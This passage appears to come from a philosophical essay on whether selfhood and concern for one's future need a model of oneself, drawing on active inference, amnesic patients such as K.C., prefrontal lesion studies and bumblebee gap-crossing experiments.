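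*G*(π) = Σₒ *Q*(*o*|π) ln[*Q*(*o*|π) / *P*(*o*)] + Σₛ *Q*(*s*|π) *H*[*P*(*o*|*s*)]

Here π is a plan and *G*(π) is its expected free energy. An outcome, *o*, is something the creature could observe, such as feeling warm, and *s* is a state of the world that it can't observe directly, such as whether a shelter is draughty. *Q*(*o*|π) is the probability the creature gives to an outcome if it follows the plan, and *Q*(*s*|π) is the same for a hidden state. *P*(*o*) expresses the creature's preferences among outcomes as if they were probabilities. *P*(*o*|*s*) is the probability of an outcome when the world is in a given state. Σ is a sum over all the outcomes or all the states. *H* is the entropy, −Σₒ *P*(*o*|*s*) ln *P*(*o*|*s*), which measures how uncertain the outcome would be even to someone who knew the hidden state.

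The first sum is the risk, or how far the predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones. The second is the ambiguity, or how loosely the outcomes depend on the state of the world.

Suppose the vole has to choose between the burrow and the log, and its preferred outcomes are warm with a probability of 0.9 and cold with a probability of 0.1. It predicts a 0.8 chance of being warm in the burrow and a 0.3 chance in the log. A sealed shelter is always warm and a draughty one is always cold, so there is no ambiguity, and only the risk counts:

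Burrow: 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ −0.0942 + 0.1386 ≈ 0.044 nats

Log: 0.3 ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1) ≈ −0.3296 + 1.3621 ≈ 1.03 nats

The vole chooses the burrow.

Ambiguity can change the ranking. Imagine a heap of leaves that is warm half the time, whatever condition the leaves are in. Its risk is about 0.51 nats and its ambiguity is ln 2, or about 0.69, for a total of 1.20. Although the heap is more likely to be warm than the log, it ranks lower because the vole would learn nothing about the leaves from feeling warm or cold there. The theory explains curiosity as a preference, other things being equal, for plans whose results are informative, such as turning on the light in a dark room.

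Oddly, a shelter that is certain to be warm has a risk of ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105 nats, which is worse than the burrow's 0.044. This happens because the preferred probability of 0.9 is a target for the predictions to match, not a measure of how strongly the vole wants warmth. A modeller who wants the vole to choose certain warmth can set the preference to 0.999, which gives the certain shelter a risk of about 0.001 and the burrow about 0.88. But the modeller has to choose that number, because the forecasts don't determine it.

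### Does the calculation refer to the vole?

A vole that does these sums is planning its own night, even though nothing in them refers to a vole. "Warm" and "cold" could be the temperatures of an egg, and a child could do the same arithmetic to choose between two nest boxes for a hamster.

The philosopher John Perry explained how this can happen in his essay "Thought without Representation" (1986). He imagined an isolated people, the Z-landers, who never travel or talk to anyone from elsewhere. When they see rain, they say "It is raining" and close their windows. Their remark is true only if it is raining in Z-land. But they have no name for Z-land and don't need one, because they only ever learn about rain that falls there, and they only ever act there. Perry would say that their thoughts *concern* Z-land without being *about* it.

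The vole could likewise predict its own warmth without representing whose warmth it is. Its "warm" and "cold" come from its own skin, and whichever plan it picks will move its own legs. The forecast is about the vole because of how its senses and muscles connect to its brain. This is similar to Ismael's point that a frog's image of a fly works without a rule to match it to flies.

Perry's point exposes a gap in Friston's fifth step. A planner's forecasts are about the results of *my* actions in the sense that they concern the planner, but nothing in its model need correspond to "my". A creature could therefore have temporal depth without a projected self-model, if its forecasts didn't represent its body, its states or what it can do. Friston could reply that a forecast which concerns the planner is enough for a basic kind of self-consciousness, but sensations concern the creature that has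 them in the same way. By that standard, the creature that merely swims and tumbles would already have basic self-consciousness, because it samples its own surroundings and moves its own body, so modelling the future wouldn't be what makes the difference.

### When a planner has to represent itself

A planner that never changes can leave itself out of its model. Suppose a vole can spend the night in a log or cross a clearing, where owls hunt, to reach its burrow. In the log, it has a 0.95 chance of surviving the night if it is well fed, but only a 0.3 chance if it is thin. If it heads for the burrow, its chance is 0.8 either way. If the vole is thin on half of all nights and doesn't represent its own fat, the best figure it can use for the log is the average, 0.625, so it will go to the burrow every night. A vole that represents its fat can stay in the log when it is well fed and avoid the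 greater risk of crossing the clearing.

A habit cued by hunger could produce the same switch, but it would help less when the vole also had to allow for the wind, a sore leg and an unfamiliar hole. Corcoran and colleagues think that goal-directed action requires a creature to predict how its internal states will change along with the world. For example, someone who decides to cook rather than buy a quick meal has to anticipate getting hungrier for an hour.

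If the vole predicts how much fat it will have left at dawn, it has a projected self-model. It still doesn't need to represent the fat as *mine*, because its only reading of fat comes from its own body.

That changes when there are several bodies. Suppose a mother vole also tracks how fat each of her pups is. She then has several readings, and before she crosses the clearing she needs to know which one belongs to the animal whose legs she is about to move. People need to do something similar when they learn about themselves from the outside, like the man who saw his own reflection in the shop window. In an example from *Perry on Self-Knowledge* (Van Leeuwen 2012), a man at an airport hears an announcement asking John Perry to come to the counter at Gate 27A, and goes because he believes that *he* is John Perry.

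Friston's distinction between self and other matters for the same reason. A creature that lives among others like itself often has to work out, as he puts it, "did I cause that or did you?" This need comes from living with others, so a creature that planned elaborately but never met another animal might never have it.

In humans, foresight and self-representation may be hard to separate. Buckner and Carroll (2007), in *Self-projection and the brain*, report that much the same network of brain regions is active when people imagine the future, remember the past and think about other people's viewpoints, and perhaps in some kinds of navigation. These abilities also emerge at a similar age. They speculate that all of these abilities rely on the same processes for imagining a perspective other than the present one. If so, someone who pictures herself at tomorrow's dinner uses the processes that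 also let her picture the dinner as her host will see it, and she has to keep track of which viewpoint will be hers. Human foresight would then usually involve an explicit representation of oneself, even though foresight in general does not require one. The evidence for this is indirect, because a brain region can contribute to two tasks in different ways.

### Confidence in one's own plans

Deane (2021), in *Consciousness in active inference*, also tries to explain consciousness with Friston's theory, but he doesn't think planning is enough to make a system a subject. The system must also estimate how far it can rely on its own plans. This reliability is called precision, the inverse of variance. A forecast is precise if results tend to fall close to it.

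In Deane's theory, a conscious system estimates the precision of its expected free energy at many levels and over many lengths of time. Someone tipping a watering can expects water to come out immediately, and also expects the plant to look a certain way in a few months if she keeps watering it. She can be more or less confident of her control over each. Deane calls this ongoing assessment "subjective valuation" and the layered model behind it a deep self-model.

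Suppose the vole has slipped on wet grass the last three times it crossed a clearing. It still ranks the burrow above the log, but it becomes less confident in its forecasts about its own running, so it hesitates. Deane thinks feelings are such changes in confidence. When things go worse than expected, we feel bad, and the bad feeling pushes us to try something else. For example, a pianist who is making no progress on a difficult piece becomes frustrated and turns to an easier one.

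An estimate of one's own reliability represents one's capacities, so it is a self-model in the sense used here. The shelter calculation included no such estimate. Deane applies the idea to depersonalisation, which he explains as a loss of confidence in one's control over almost everything. On his account, the person stops seeing opportunities to act, and the world looks flat. If this is right, it is evidence that planning is not sufficient for an ordinary sense of self, because people with depersonalisation can often arrange to see a doctor, which takes planning. But the patients' reports do not show that a loss of confidence causes the condition. Metzinger's theory can also accommodate these reports, by supposing that the brain has left some experiences out of the self-model.

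Deane's theory gives claim 1 limited support. The estimates start with the movement of a limb over the next moment, and he does not rule out a creature that has only such short-range estimates. That creature would monitor its control over the present and the immediate future, but would have no idea how it would be doing by dawn.

An estimate of reliability also probably doesn't have to involve feeling. A driverless car could slow down on ice because it predicted that it would steer badly. Deane can reply that the car has nothing at stake. In organisms, he says, the outcomes that count include a viable body temperature and other conditions the body must maintain to stay alive. That is reasonable, but it means the stakes come from the body's needs, and the deep self-model only tracks how well the organism can meet them.

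### How forecasts affect the body

Self-in-context models are more directly connected to feeling. Koban and colleagues suppose that the brain first infers what kind of situation the person is in. Someone who is shoved in a crowd will react differently if she thinks it was an accident, or if a small child did it. The brain then compresses many details into a simple representation, such as "alone in a dangerous place", and uses it to predict what will happen next. This compression lets the models carry over to unfamiliar places, and one word can change a prediction.

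Koban and colleagues claim that a self-in-context model becomes affective (it carries feeling and motivates behaviour) when it bears on the person's current or future well-being. The model's predictions then affect the body through the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps to build these models. This region connects to the hypothalamus and the brainstem, which influence heart rate, hormones and inflammation. Patients with damage to it provide one test of the theory.

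Koban and colleagues support this with studies of stress. Giving a speech to a panel of critical judges temporarily raises markers of inflammation in the blood, although the judges do the speaker no physical harm. In people with coronary artery disease, social stress can reduce the supply of blood to the heart, and those who react this way are more likely to die in the following five years. Koban and colleagues trace such stress to what people imagine, for instance that a judge's displeasure means they will fail at work.

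The studies make it plausible that human bodies respond to imagined prospects. They are less good at separating those responses from reactions to the present. A speaker may be afraid for her career, but she may also find it unpleasant that people are frowning at her now.

A forecast could cause the whole reaction without being the source of concern. On this theory, self-in-context models connect situations to signals of *current* pleasure and pain, and they also extend the representation of well-being into the past and future. Locke explained concern in the same order, starting with the capacity for pleasure and pain and then asking how far concern extends. If a model becomes affective when it bears on well-being, we can predict which forecasts will move a person whose well-being already matters to her, but we still can't explain why it matters to her.

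### Optimism about persisting

Some defenders of Friston's theory think that concern for survival is built into any system that lasts. Hohwy, in *The Self-Evidencing Agent*, describes a "modest optimism", the belief that the world allows us to go on existing. The argument is that every organism is always at risk of falling into disorder, and eventually does. An impartial observer might therefore expect a vole to fall apart. But if the vole expected this too, and acted to make its expectations come true, it would stop eating. So a creature that survives must, in effect, expect to find ways of surviving. In the strongest version of this view, the highest level of every such creature's model contains the belief "I exist".

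In experiments, people, rats, goats, bees and many other animals tend to overestimate the chance of good outcomes and underestimate the chance of bad ones. Supporters of the view suggest that this bias expresses a deeper optimism about existing.

The experiments measure only one of two kinds of optimism. Friston's theory represents preferences as probabilities, so a vole that prefers warmth "expects" it, and even the simplest swimming creature is an optimist in this sense. The bias in the experiments is a tendency to misjudge the odds. It may have a more ordinary explanation, since an animal that overrates its chances tries more things and so finds more food. The bias doesn't always help. One line of research associates optimism with a better immune response to brief stress and a worse one when the stress lasts more than a week. We would expect this of a strategy that works in some conditions,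 and it is harder to reconcile with the idea that nothing could exist without optimism.

Expecting to survive is also different from wanting to. According to Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), critics of theories like Friston's object that probabilistic beliefs alone can't explain action, which also requires desires. The critics' favourite example is that creatures that only tried to avoid surprise would find a dark room and stay there. The usual reply is that a vole in a dark room would soon be hungry, and hunger is a surprising state for a vole. The reply is correct, but it works because the vole's preferred outcomes already include having enough to eat.

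A man with a terminal illness may expect to be dead by spring and badly want to live. The formula can represent him by giving death a high probability in *Q*(*o*|π), whatever he does, and life a high probability in *P*(*o*). But *P*(*o*) then functions as a desire rather than a forecast, and no medical evidence will revise it. Deane accepts something like this when he says that an organism's basic expectations about its body do not change in response to what it perceives, and that it has to act to fulfil them.

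The vole's preferences can also change while its forecasts stay the same. If its preferences assigned a probability of 0.9 to cold and 0.1 to warm, the burrow would have a risk of about 1.36 nats and the log about 0.15. The vole would foresee a freezing night as clearly as before and choose the log. Such voles would soon die out, as Friston could reply, and this explains why voles like warmth. But that explanation depends on which of their ancestors survived, and it would be just as good if none of those ancestors had ever foreseen anything.

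## What happens to people who cannot picture their own future?

In 1981, a thirty-year-old Canadian man whom researchers call K.C. had a motorcycle accident that left him unable to remember any event from his own life. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, he lost almost all of his hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobes that helps form and retrieve memories, and the accident damaged several other regions. His intelligence, language and short-term memory survived, as did most of the facts he had learned before the accident. He knew that his brother had died, for example, but couldn't recall a single moment they had spent together.

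The psychologist Endel Tulving asked K.C. what he would be doing the next day. After 15 seconds of silence, K.C. said he didn't know. He still remembered the question. When Tulving asked what his mind was like as he tried to answer it, he said "Blank, I guess", and compared it to being in an empty room and being told to find a chair.

K.C. may be a counterexample to claims 1 and 2, that a projected self-model is necessary for being a self and for normative concern. He held conversations, made choices and described his own character, so it is hard to deny that he was a self. His case refutes the claims only if he had no projected self-model at all, and he may have had one even though he couldn't picture tomorrow.

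### Tulving's view

Addis and Schacter (2025), in *Episodic Future Thinking*, define episodic future thinking as the capacity to imagine specific events that one may experience. A woman who has a dental appointment on Friday uses this capacity when she pictures the lamp above the chair and tenses up. She may also know that the appointment will hurt without picturing it, much as she knows that Friday comes after Thursday.

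Tulving thought that these two ways of thinking about Friday involve different kinds of awareness. In his view, knowing a fact about oneself is like knowing any other fact, but reliving a past event or imagining oneself living through a future one requires autonoetic (self-knowing) awareness. *An asymmetry in past and future mental time travel following vmPFC damage* (Ciaramelli, Anelli and Frassinetti, 2020) describes this as awareness of oneself as existing across one's personal past, present and future. If Tulving was right, K.C. could neither relive his past nor imagine his future because he had lost this awareness.

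Later research confirmed that damage to the hippocampus tends to impair memory and imagination together, but gave less support to the idea that both rely on a special awareness of time. Patients with this damage also have trouble imagining scenes not set at any particular time, and Addis and Schacter report that constructing such scenes engages many of the same brain regions as remembering and imagining the future. K.C.'s mind may therefore have been blank because he couldn't put together the details of a scene. If so, he could still have understood that he had a future.

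### What K.C. knew about time

*Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* (Craver, Kwan and colleagues, 2014) argues that K.C. did understand this. In one interview, he defined the future as events that haven't happened yet. He said that a person can change the future "by doing different things" but can't change the past. When the researchers gave him 15 events from his life before the accident, he put ten in the right order, and four of the five he misplaced were events he no longer knew about. He placed events too close to the present, perhaps because he thought he was about ten years younger than he was.

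K.C. might have been able to talk about time without appreciating what it meant for him, a possibility Craver and colleagues compare to the way people blind from birth can use visual metaphors correctly. They therefore gave him a standard questionnaire about attitudes to time. His highest scores were for a positive view of his past and an orientation towards the future. He scored in the first percentile for hedonism and only slightly higher for fatalism, although a man stuck in the present might be expected to live for pleasure or to think that nothing he did would make any difference. Three other people with amnesia, D.G., D.A. and H.C., also had low or ordinary scores for hedonism and fatalism.

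K.C.'s answers reflected how his personality had changed after his accident. Before it, he had worked as a roadie for rock bands, drunk a good deal and taken risks on motorcycles. Afterwards he was calm and quiet, and when Tulving asked him to describe his personality, he described the new one. He had updated his self-model although he could not remember any occasion on which he had behaved in this new way. Still, a questionnaire measures what someone says about himself, and K.C. might have acted quite differently from how he described himself.

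### Choosing between sooner and later rewards

Most people would rather have $2,000 today than in ten years, and many would accept much less than $2,000 to avoid the wait. Psychologists call this delay discounting. They measure it by varying the immediate amount until the person has no preference between the two offers. A common formula for the result is

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

where *A* is the delayed amount, *D* is the delay, *V* is the immediate amount that the person finds equally attractive, and *k* measures how steeply they discount. Someone with a *k* of 0.25 per year would treat $2,000 in ten years as worth about $571 today. If *k* were 1, it would be worth about $182. If the person ignored the delay, *k* would be 0 and the value would remain $2,000.

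Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2011), in *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel*, found that K.C. discounted future rewards systematically, at a rate within the range of the comparison group. A man stuck in the present might instead have discounted very steeply, if he cared only about the present, or always chosen the larger amount, if delays meant nothing to him. Craver and colleagues report K.C.'s results for rewards of $100 and $2,000, with delays of up to ten years, alongside those of 18 people without amnesia. His discounting curves were statistically indistinguishable from those of controls his age. D.G., D.A. and H.C. also chose much as their controls did.

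Craver and colleagues also looked for signs that K.C. anticipated regret, using a puzzle named after the economist Maurice Allais. In a typical version, people first choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, and many of the same people choose the chance of $5 million. The second pair is the first pair with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from both options, so according to standard decision theory the preference shouldn't change. One explanation is that people imagine how they would feel if they turned down a certain million and got nothing. K.C. was as susceptible to the effect as the controls.

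This is weak evidence that K.C. anticipated regret, because the effect has other explanations, such as that people may give extra weight to certainty. He could say what regret was and what a regretful person might do, but he couldn't think of anything that he, his mother or Richard Nixon might regret.

The choices about money are better evidence that he took his own future into account. To value $2,000 in five years, a person normally has to assume that he will still be around and that the money will be useful to him. This is a very sparse projected self-model, which places him in a situation that hasn't happened yet and predicts that he will be better off there with the money. K.C.'s case therefore refutes only the stronger versions of claims 1 and 2, on which a self, or a creature with concern, has to be able to imagine particular events in its future.

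K.C. may only have been following a rule, such as "large sums are worth waiting for". Patients may find such a rule easier to use when they don't really have to wait. Patt et al. (2023) gave people with hippocampal damage the usual hypothetical choices and also a task in which they experienced the delays. The patients chose normally in the hypothetical task, but in the experienced one they kept choosing the delayed reward even as the delay grew longer. This limits what we can infer from K.C.'s choices, which were hypothetical. But these patients were too willing to wait, which is the opposite of what we would expect of people who cared only about the present.

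Picturing the future does seem to affect how much people value it. Healthy adults discount future rewards less when researchers prompt them to imagine what they will do with them. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* describes an experiment in which such prompts had no effect on people with hippocampal amnesia, although in other research most of the amnesic patients did discount less when prompted. *Subjective Time in Dementia* reports that people with Alzheimer's disease who have more trouble with memory and future thinking discount more steeply. The disease damages much else, so this doesn't show that poorer imagination causes the steeper discounting. Together with K.C.'s results, these findings suggest that people can care about the future without picturing it, but that picturing it vividly can make them care more.

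### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

According to Koban and colleagues, predictions about a person's well-being affect the body through the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. If they are right, damage to this region should affect how people think about themselves and react to their prospects, even when their memory is fairly good. In patients, the damage usually comes from a burst artery at the front of the brain.

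Verfaellie, Wank and colleagues (2019), in *Self-related processing and future thinking*, compared eight such patients with eight people who had amnesia from damage to the medial temporal lobes, the area that includes the hippocampus. Each group had 16 healthy controls. Everyone spent up to three minutes describing each of ten events that might happen in a few years' time. Half of the events were to happen to them, such as a Fourth of July cookout, and half to someone they knew slightly, such as their house cleaner getting a surprise visit from an old friend. The researchers counted the details specific to each event, and the averages were as follows:

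| Group | Events about oneself | Events about another person |
|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal patients | 8.2 | 9.4 |
| Their controls | 17.9 | 13.0 |
| Medial temporal patients | 9.0 | 5.2 |
| Their controls | 21.3 | 17.4 |

The medial temporal patients gave few details about anybody, but seven of the eight gave more about themselves than about the other person, as healthy people tend to. Only two of the eight prefrontal patients did. Poor memory doesn't explain the difference, because the three prefrontal patients with good memory described other people's futures as fully as the controls did but gave no more detail about their own.

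This suggests that someone can lose detail without losing the advantage that people normally have in thinking about themselves. The prefrontal patients' loss was far from total. One of them, imagining a power cut in winter, described walking down 32 floors with other people and being given cognac at a nearby hotel. Both groups of patients also used slightly fewer words such as "I" and "we" than their controls, so this measure did not distinguish the two patient groups.

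Earlier studies gave conflicting results. Jake Kurczek and colleagues (2015) found that patients with prefrontal damage described events in as much detail as controls but referred to themselves less. Elena Bertossi and colleagues (2016) found that such patients gave too little detail whether the event involved themselves, a close friend or a distant acquaintance. Verfaellie and colleagues point out that the healthy people in Bertossi's study showed no advantage for events about themselves, so the patients had no such advantage to lose. They suggest this was because Bertossi prompted people with single words, so they had to invent the whole event before elaborating on it.

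Stendardi, Biscotto and colleagues (2021), in *Present and future self in memory*, tested self-reference without asking anyone to tell a story. People usually remember an adjective better if they have considered whether it describes them. Seven patients with prefrontal damage, eight with damage elsewhere in the brain and 23 healthy people rated how well adjectives such as "sincere" described them now, or would describe them in ten years. They did the same for Gerry Scotti, an Italian television presenter of about their age. Fifteen minutes later, they took a surprise test in which they had to pick out the adjectives they had seen.

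The researchers scored memory as the proportion of old words that people recognised minus the proportion of new words that they wrongly claimed to recognise. Healthy people scored 0.48 for words they had applied to their present selves and 0.27 for words they had applied to the present Scotti. For words applied to their future selves and the future Scotti, they scored 0.43 and 0.25. The patients with other damage had poorer memories, but they also did better with words about themselves. The prefrontal patients averaged 0.085 for both words about themselves and words about Scotti.

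Stendardi and colleagues had expected the patients to lose the advantage for the present self but keep it for the future self, because brain scans of healthy people show less activity in this region when they think about their future selves. The patients had lost both, so the damage affects more than a projected self-model. They were also less certain of which traits they had or would have, averaging 2.64 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.05 for healthy people and 3.25 for the other patients. But they took no longer than anyone else to rate themselves, and their ratings did not differ significantly, so they still had an idea of who they were and would be.

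Ciaramelli and colleagues looked for a difficulty specific to the future. They asked seven patients with prefrontal damage, seven with other brain damage and 16 healthy people to imagine that it was ten years ago, the present or ten years from now. Participants then heard the names of events, such as a first child or Barack Obama's election, and said whether each had already happened by that time. The prefrontal patients made errors 21 per cent of the time when imagining themselves in the future, 12 per cent in the past and 8 per cent in the present. Healthy people made errors 3, 4 and 1 per cent of the time. In an earlier study with the same method, an amnesic patient with damage to both medial temporal lobes showed no such impairment.

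The prefrontal patients were right on 79 per cent of trials, while guessing would have been right on about half, so they could usually work out what would have happened by a given time in the future. Ciaramelli and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the patients were "unable to project themselves to the future". The patients also had trouble with public events as well as personal ones, which suggests that part of the problem was with reasoning about time.

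### Do these patients care less about their future?

Ciaramelli and colleagues report that patients with prefrontal damage discount delayed rewards steeply, unlike patients with medial temporal damage. They attribute this partly to the prefrontal patients' difficulty taking the perspective of their future selves. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah, however, concluded in 2005 that prefrontal damage affects how people frame the future but not how they discount rewards.

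More evidence comes from a gambling game in which players draw cards from several decks. Some decks pay large prizes but lose money over time, while others pay smaller prizes but make money. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reviews how patients with each kind of damage played. Those with prefrontal damage tended to prefer the risky decks with large prizes, and their skin conductance, which rises with sweating, hardly changed during the game. Patients with hippocampal damage never learned which decks were better, but their skin conductance changed both before and after they drew a card.

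This fits Koban and colleagues' view that the prefrontal region links predictions to bodily reactions, and it shows that a person's body can react to what may happen next even when their model of the game is poor. The prefrontal patients still cared about the outcome. They wanted the large prizes, and the review suggests that they were reacting impulsively to recent wins. In Stendardi's experiment, they rated having or lacking particular traits as somewhat less important to them than healthy people did, with an average of 2.73 against 3.13, but their ratings did not differ significantly from those of patients with other damage. If their concern has changed, it seems to have become more focused on the present, as we would expect if concern for oneself does not have to start with the future.

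### People who feel distant from their future selves

Some people without brain damage, including the philosopher Galen Strawson, say that they have no sense of existing over time. Gold and Kyratsous (2017) explain in *Self and identity in borderline personality disorder* that Strawson distinguishes "diachronics", who experience themselves as persisting into the past and future, from "episodics" like himself, who experience the self as existing only now. Despite the name, Strawson's episodics still have episodic memory. They know that they belong to a human being with a past and a future, but they don't feel that *they* were there or will be. Strawson thinks this can be a perfectly good way to live.

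If Strawson's description of himself is accurate, a person can be a self without feeling extended in time. This counts against a theory that makes the feeling necessary. But claim 1 is about having a model of one's own future, and Strawson can predict how next week will go for him. Introspection may also mislead him about how he thinks of next week when he isn't doing philosophy.

A similar loss of continuity can be part of a serious illness. Gold and Kyratsous describe people with borderline personality disorder who identify only with what they feel at the moment and have no sense of continuing over time. They may also feel chronically empty and criticise themselves harshly. Their suffering suggests that things can matter to people who don't feel connected to a later self.

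Most people fall somewhere in between. The psychologist Hal Hershfield and his colleagues asked people to show how similar they felt to themselves in ten years' time by choosing from pairs of circles that overlapped by different amounts. Those who chose more overlap tended to have saved more money, but this could be because saving makes people feel secure about who they will be. In the team's later experiments, people who saw a digitally aged version of their own face in virtual reality put more of a hypothetical sum towards retirement. That is better evidence that how people represent their future selves affects their choices, although an aged face may work by making old age vivid rather than by making people feel closer to their future selves.

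Some psychologists infer that we treat our future selves rather like other people. Stendardi's healthy participants remembered words about their own future much better than words about Scotti's, which is evidence against taking this too literally. In any case, two people can make the same forecast about their retirement and feel quite differently about their retired selves. How much someone cares about a future self therefore depends on more than being able to foresee that self's circumstances.

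### Fear of death among Buddhist monastics

The English philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection and continuity, such as overlapping memories and intentions, and that there is no further fact about whether a later person will be me. Believing this made his own death seem less bad to him. Many Buddhists also hold that there is no lasting self, and that understanding this frees people from fear.

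Shaun Nichols, Nina Strohminger and colleagues tested the idea in *Death and the Self* (2018) by comparing Tibetan Buddhist monastics with lay Tibetans, lay Bhutanese, Hindus and Westerners. The monastics were especially firm in denying that the self continues over time, so the researchers predicted that they would fear death less and be more generous. But the monastics feared death more than any other group did. They were also less willing than the others to give up a slightly longer life so that somebody else could live longer.

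The result shows that people can sincerely deny having a lasting self and still be very afraid of dying, which is a problem for anyone who thinks fear of death rests on an explicit belief in such a self. It doesn't show that the doctrine makes people more afraid, because the groups differed in many ways. People who fear death may be more likely to enter a monastery, and monks and nuns may spend more time thinking about death than others. The result also doesn't show what would happen to someone who had absorbed the doctrine through decades of meditation, instead of learning to accept it as true.

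The study does not test claim 2 either, or the modest claim that concern for persistence requires a projected self-model. A monk who denies that he has a self can still imagine lying ill in his room and predict that one day he will stop breathing. His theory of the self may not affect the models he uses to guide his life, just as someone who knows how a visual illusion works still sees it.

### What survives without episodic future thinking

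The minimal self survived in K.C., who knew that he was the one answering Tulving's questions. It also survives, in an altered form, in some other people with severe amnesia. *Subjective experience of ‘Stream of Consciousness Impairment’ in three patients* describes three people at a hospital in Toulouse who repeatedly felt that they had just woken up. One of them said, "I feel like I'm re-existing today", and another felt as if they were "here without being here". Their sense of being present was disturbed, but each of them was still a subject who found the situation strange. They could also complete a sentence, which takes some anticipation, so their cases don't show whether the minimal self depends on expecting the next moment.

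K.C. also kept much of his extended self. He knew the outline of his past, and he knew that he had a future and could affect it, but he could no longer relive his past or imagine his future from the inside. Tulving's distinction is useful for describing this loss, even if the cause turns out to be an inability to construct scenes.

Of the forms of concern that may survive in people who cannot picture their own future, interest in later rewards has the best evidence, because researchers have measured it. K.C. was content with his life and willing to wait for money. Craver and colleagues' tests cover money, regret and general attitudes to time, but not the fear of death, so they don't show whether K.C. cared about going on living, or whether being unable to picture his life continuing weakened that concern.

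All of these conclusions rest on very few people. K.C. had damage well beyond the hippocampus. He discounted rewards within the normal range, but the accident may still have changed how he did so, since nobody had measured it when he was a thrill-seeking young man. The prefrontal studies had seven or eight patients each, with damage that varied among them, and groups this small can easily hide a real difference. Ciaramelli and colleagues found that three of their seven patients with other damage had trouble projecting themselves into the future, although that group's average was normal.

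K.C. also had thirty years of ordinary foresight before his accident. He may have learned then what money is for and why waiting can be worthwhile, and remembered this after he lost his foresight. H.C. is a better test because she has developmental amnesia, a memory impairment that begins early in life. She too made ordinary choices between sooner and later rewards. But people with developmental amnesia can often recall some events, and H.C. grew up among people who could tell her about her future, so even her case can't show how a creature would fare if it had never known it had a future.

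## Do animals represent their own bodies as things in the world?

Unlike K.C. and H.C., animals have nobody to tell them about the future, so they may show more clearly what a creature without foresight can be like. But to represent how its body will be tonight, an animal must be able to represent its body as it is now. Researchers have looked for models of the present body in insects, fish, dogs and elephants. Some of the behaviour they found requires hardly any self-representation, while some is hard to explain without it.

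### Sensations that animals cause themselves

When a vole turns its head to the left, the field slides to the right across its view, just as it would if the field were moving. The vole has to treat the two cases differently, because only in the second is something happening around it. Biologists call the sensations caused by an animal's own movements reafference.

In 1950, the German biologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt described how a fly might distinguish its own movement from movement around it. They put a hoverfly in a drum with stripes on the inside. When the drum turned to the right, the fly turned right as well, a reflex that would keep it on course in a gust of wind. When the fly turned left on its own, the stripes also moved to the right across its view, but it did not turn back. To test whether the fly was ignoring its eyes while it turned, they twisted its head upside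 down and fixed it there, so that it saw rightward motion as leftward. A fly that ignored its eyes would have moved normally, but this one went round in circles. They concluded that the fly's brain keeps a copy of each command to turn, uses it to predict how the view will shift, and corrects only for any difference between the predicted and actual shift. With its head upside down, the fly saw the opposite of the predicted shift, so each correction made the error worse.

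Frith's explanation of the sense of agency relies on the same kind of copy. A very simple mechanism can separate what an animal does from what happens to it, though one might credit the fly with a basic self-model for doing so. A cricket chirps loudly enough to overwhelm its own hearing, and in 2006 James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig reported that one pair of nerve cells dampens the cricket's response to sound during each chirp. Those cells signal when the wings are moving, but not the cricket's size, posture or health. An animal can therefore tell the sensations it causes from others without a model of its whole body.

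### Bumblebees and narrow gaps

Bumblebees have to fly through dense vegetation, and damage to their wings is permanent. Workers in one colony also vary a lot in size, so a gap that is easy for one can be dangerous for another. Ravi, Siesenop and colleagues (2020), in *Bumblebees perceive the spatial layout of their environment*, filmed over 400 flights through a tunnel between a hive and a feeding area. They sometimes blocked the tunnel with a wall that had a gap 20 to 60 millimetres wide, and removed the wall after each flight so that the bees wouldn't get used to it.

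The bees swung from side to side in front of the gap before going through. If the gap was tight, they turned and flew through sideways, which helps because a bee's body is much shorter than its wingspan. One bee with a wingspan of 27 millimetres got through a 25-millimetre gap this way. Another bee of nearly the same size hardly turned to go through a 50-millimetre gap.

How much a bee turned depended on the width of the gap relative to its own wingspan, and so did the time it spent looking. Ravi and colleagues fitted the looking time with the formula

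*t* = 2.344 × (*G*/*W*)^−1.842

where *G* is the width of the gap and *W* is the wingspan. A bee facing a gap twice as wide as its wingspan spent about 28 per cent as long looking as a bee whose wingspan matched the gap. People do something similar. According to Giurfa and Luyat (2021), in *Gap affordance judgments in bumblebees*, we start to turn our shoulders when an opening is less than about 1.3 times as wide as they are, whether we are large or small.

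A bee could do this without representing its wingspan. As it swings sideways, the edges of the gap appear to move, and the gap's width is the bee's sideways speed times the time it takes to cross from one edge to the other. If a bee always swings at ten of its own wingspans per second, a gap that takes 0.2 seconds to cross is two wingspans wide. The bee could then use the rule "turn if the crossing takes less than 0.15 seconds", which includes neither the gap's width nor the bee's. A bee that swung at a different speed would need a different threshold, which it might learn.

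Giurfa and Luyat favour an explanation of this kind. They argue that the apparent motion is already related to body size, because smaller bees fly faster than larger ones, and that bees could improve the match through harmless collisions with grass and leaves. Ravi and colleagues doubt that trial and error alone is enough, because collisions can also ruin a wing. But they too suggest that bees adjust their vision to their bodies as they develop, and they caution that their results don't imply that bees have an internal model of their bodies or are aware of their size.

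The same question arises for other animals that pick openings of the right size, including snakes, rats, ferrets, crows and dogs, according to *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)*. A vole could test a burrow by putting its head in and backing out if its whiskers bent. This would stop working well if the vole got fat, because its whiskers wouldn't grow to match. If an animal took account of a recent change in its size before it touched anything, that would be better evidence of a self-model.

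### Animals that get in their own way

Toddlers under about 18 months tend to have trouble handing over a blanket they are sitting on. They pull at it, fail and give up. Older children get off it first, which suggests they understand that their own weight is the problem.

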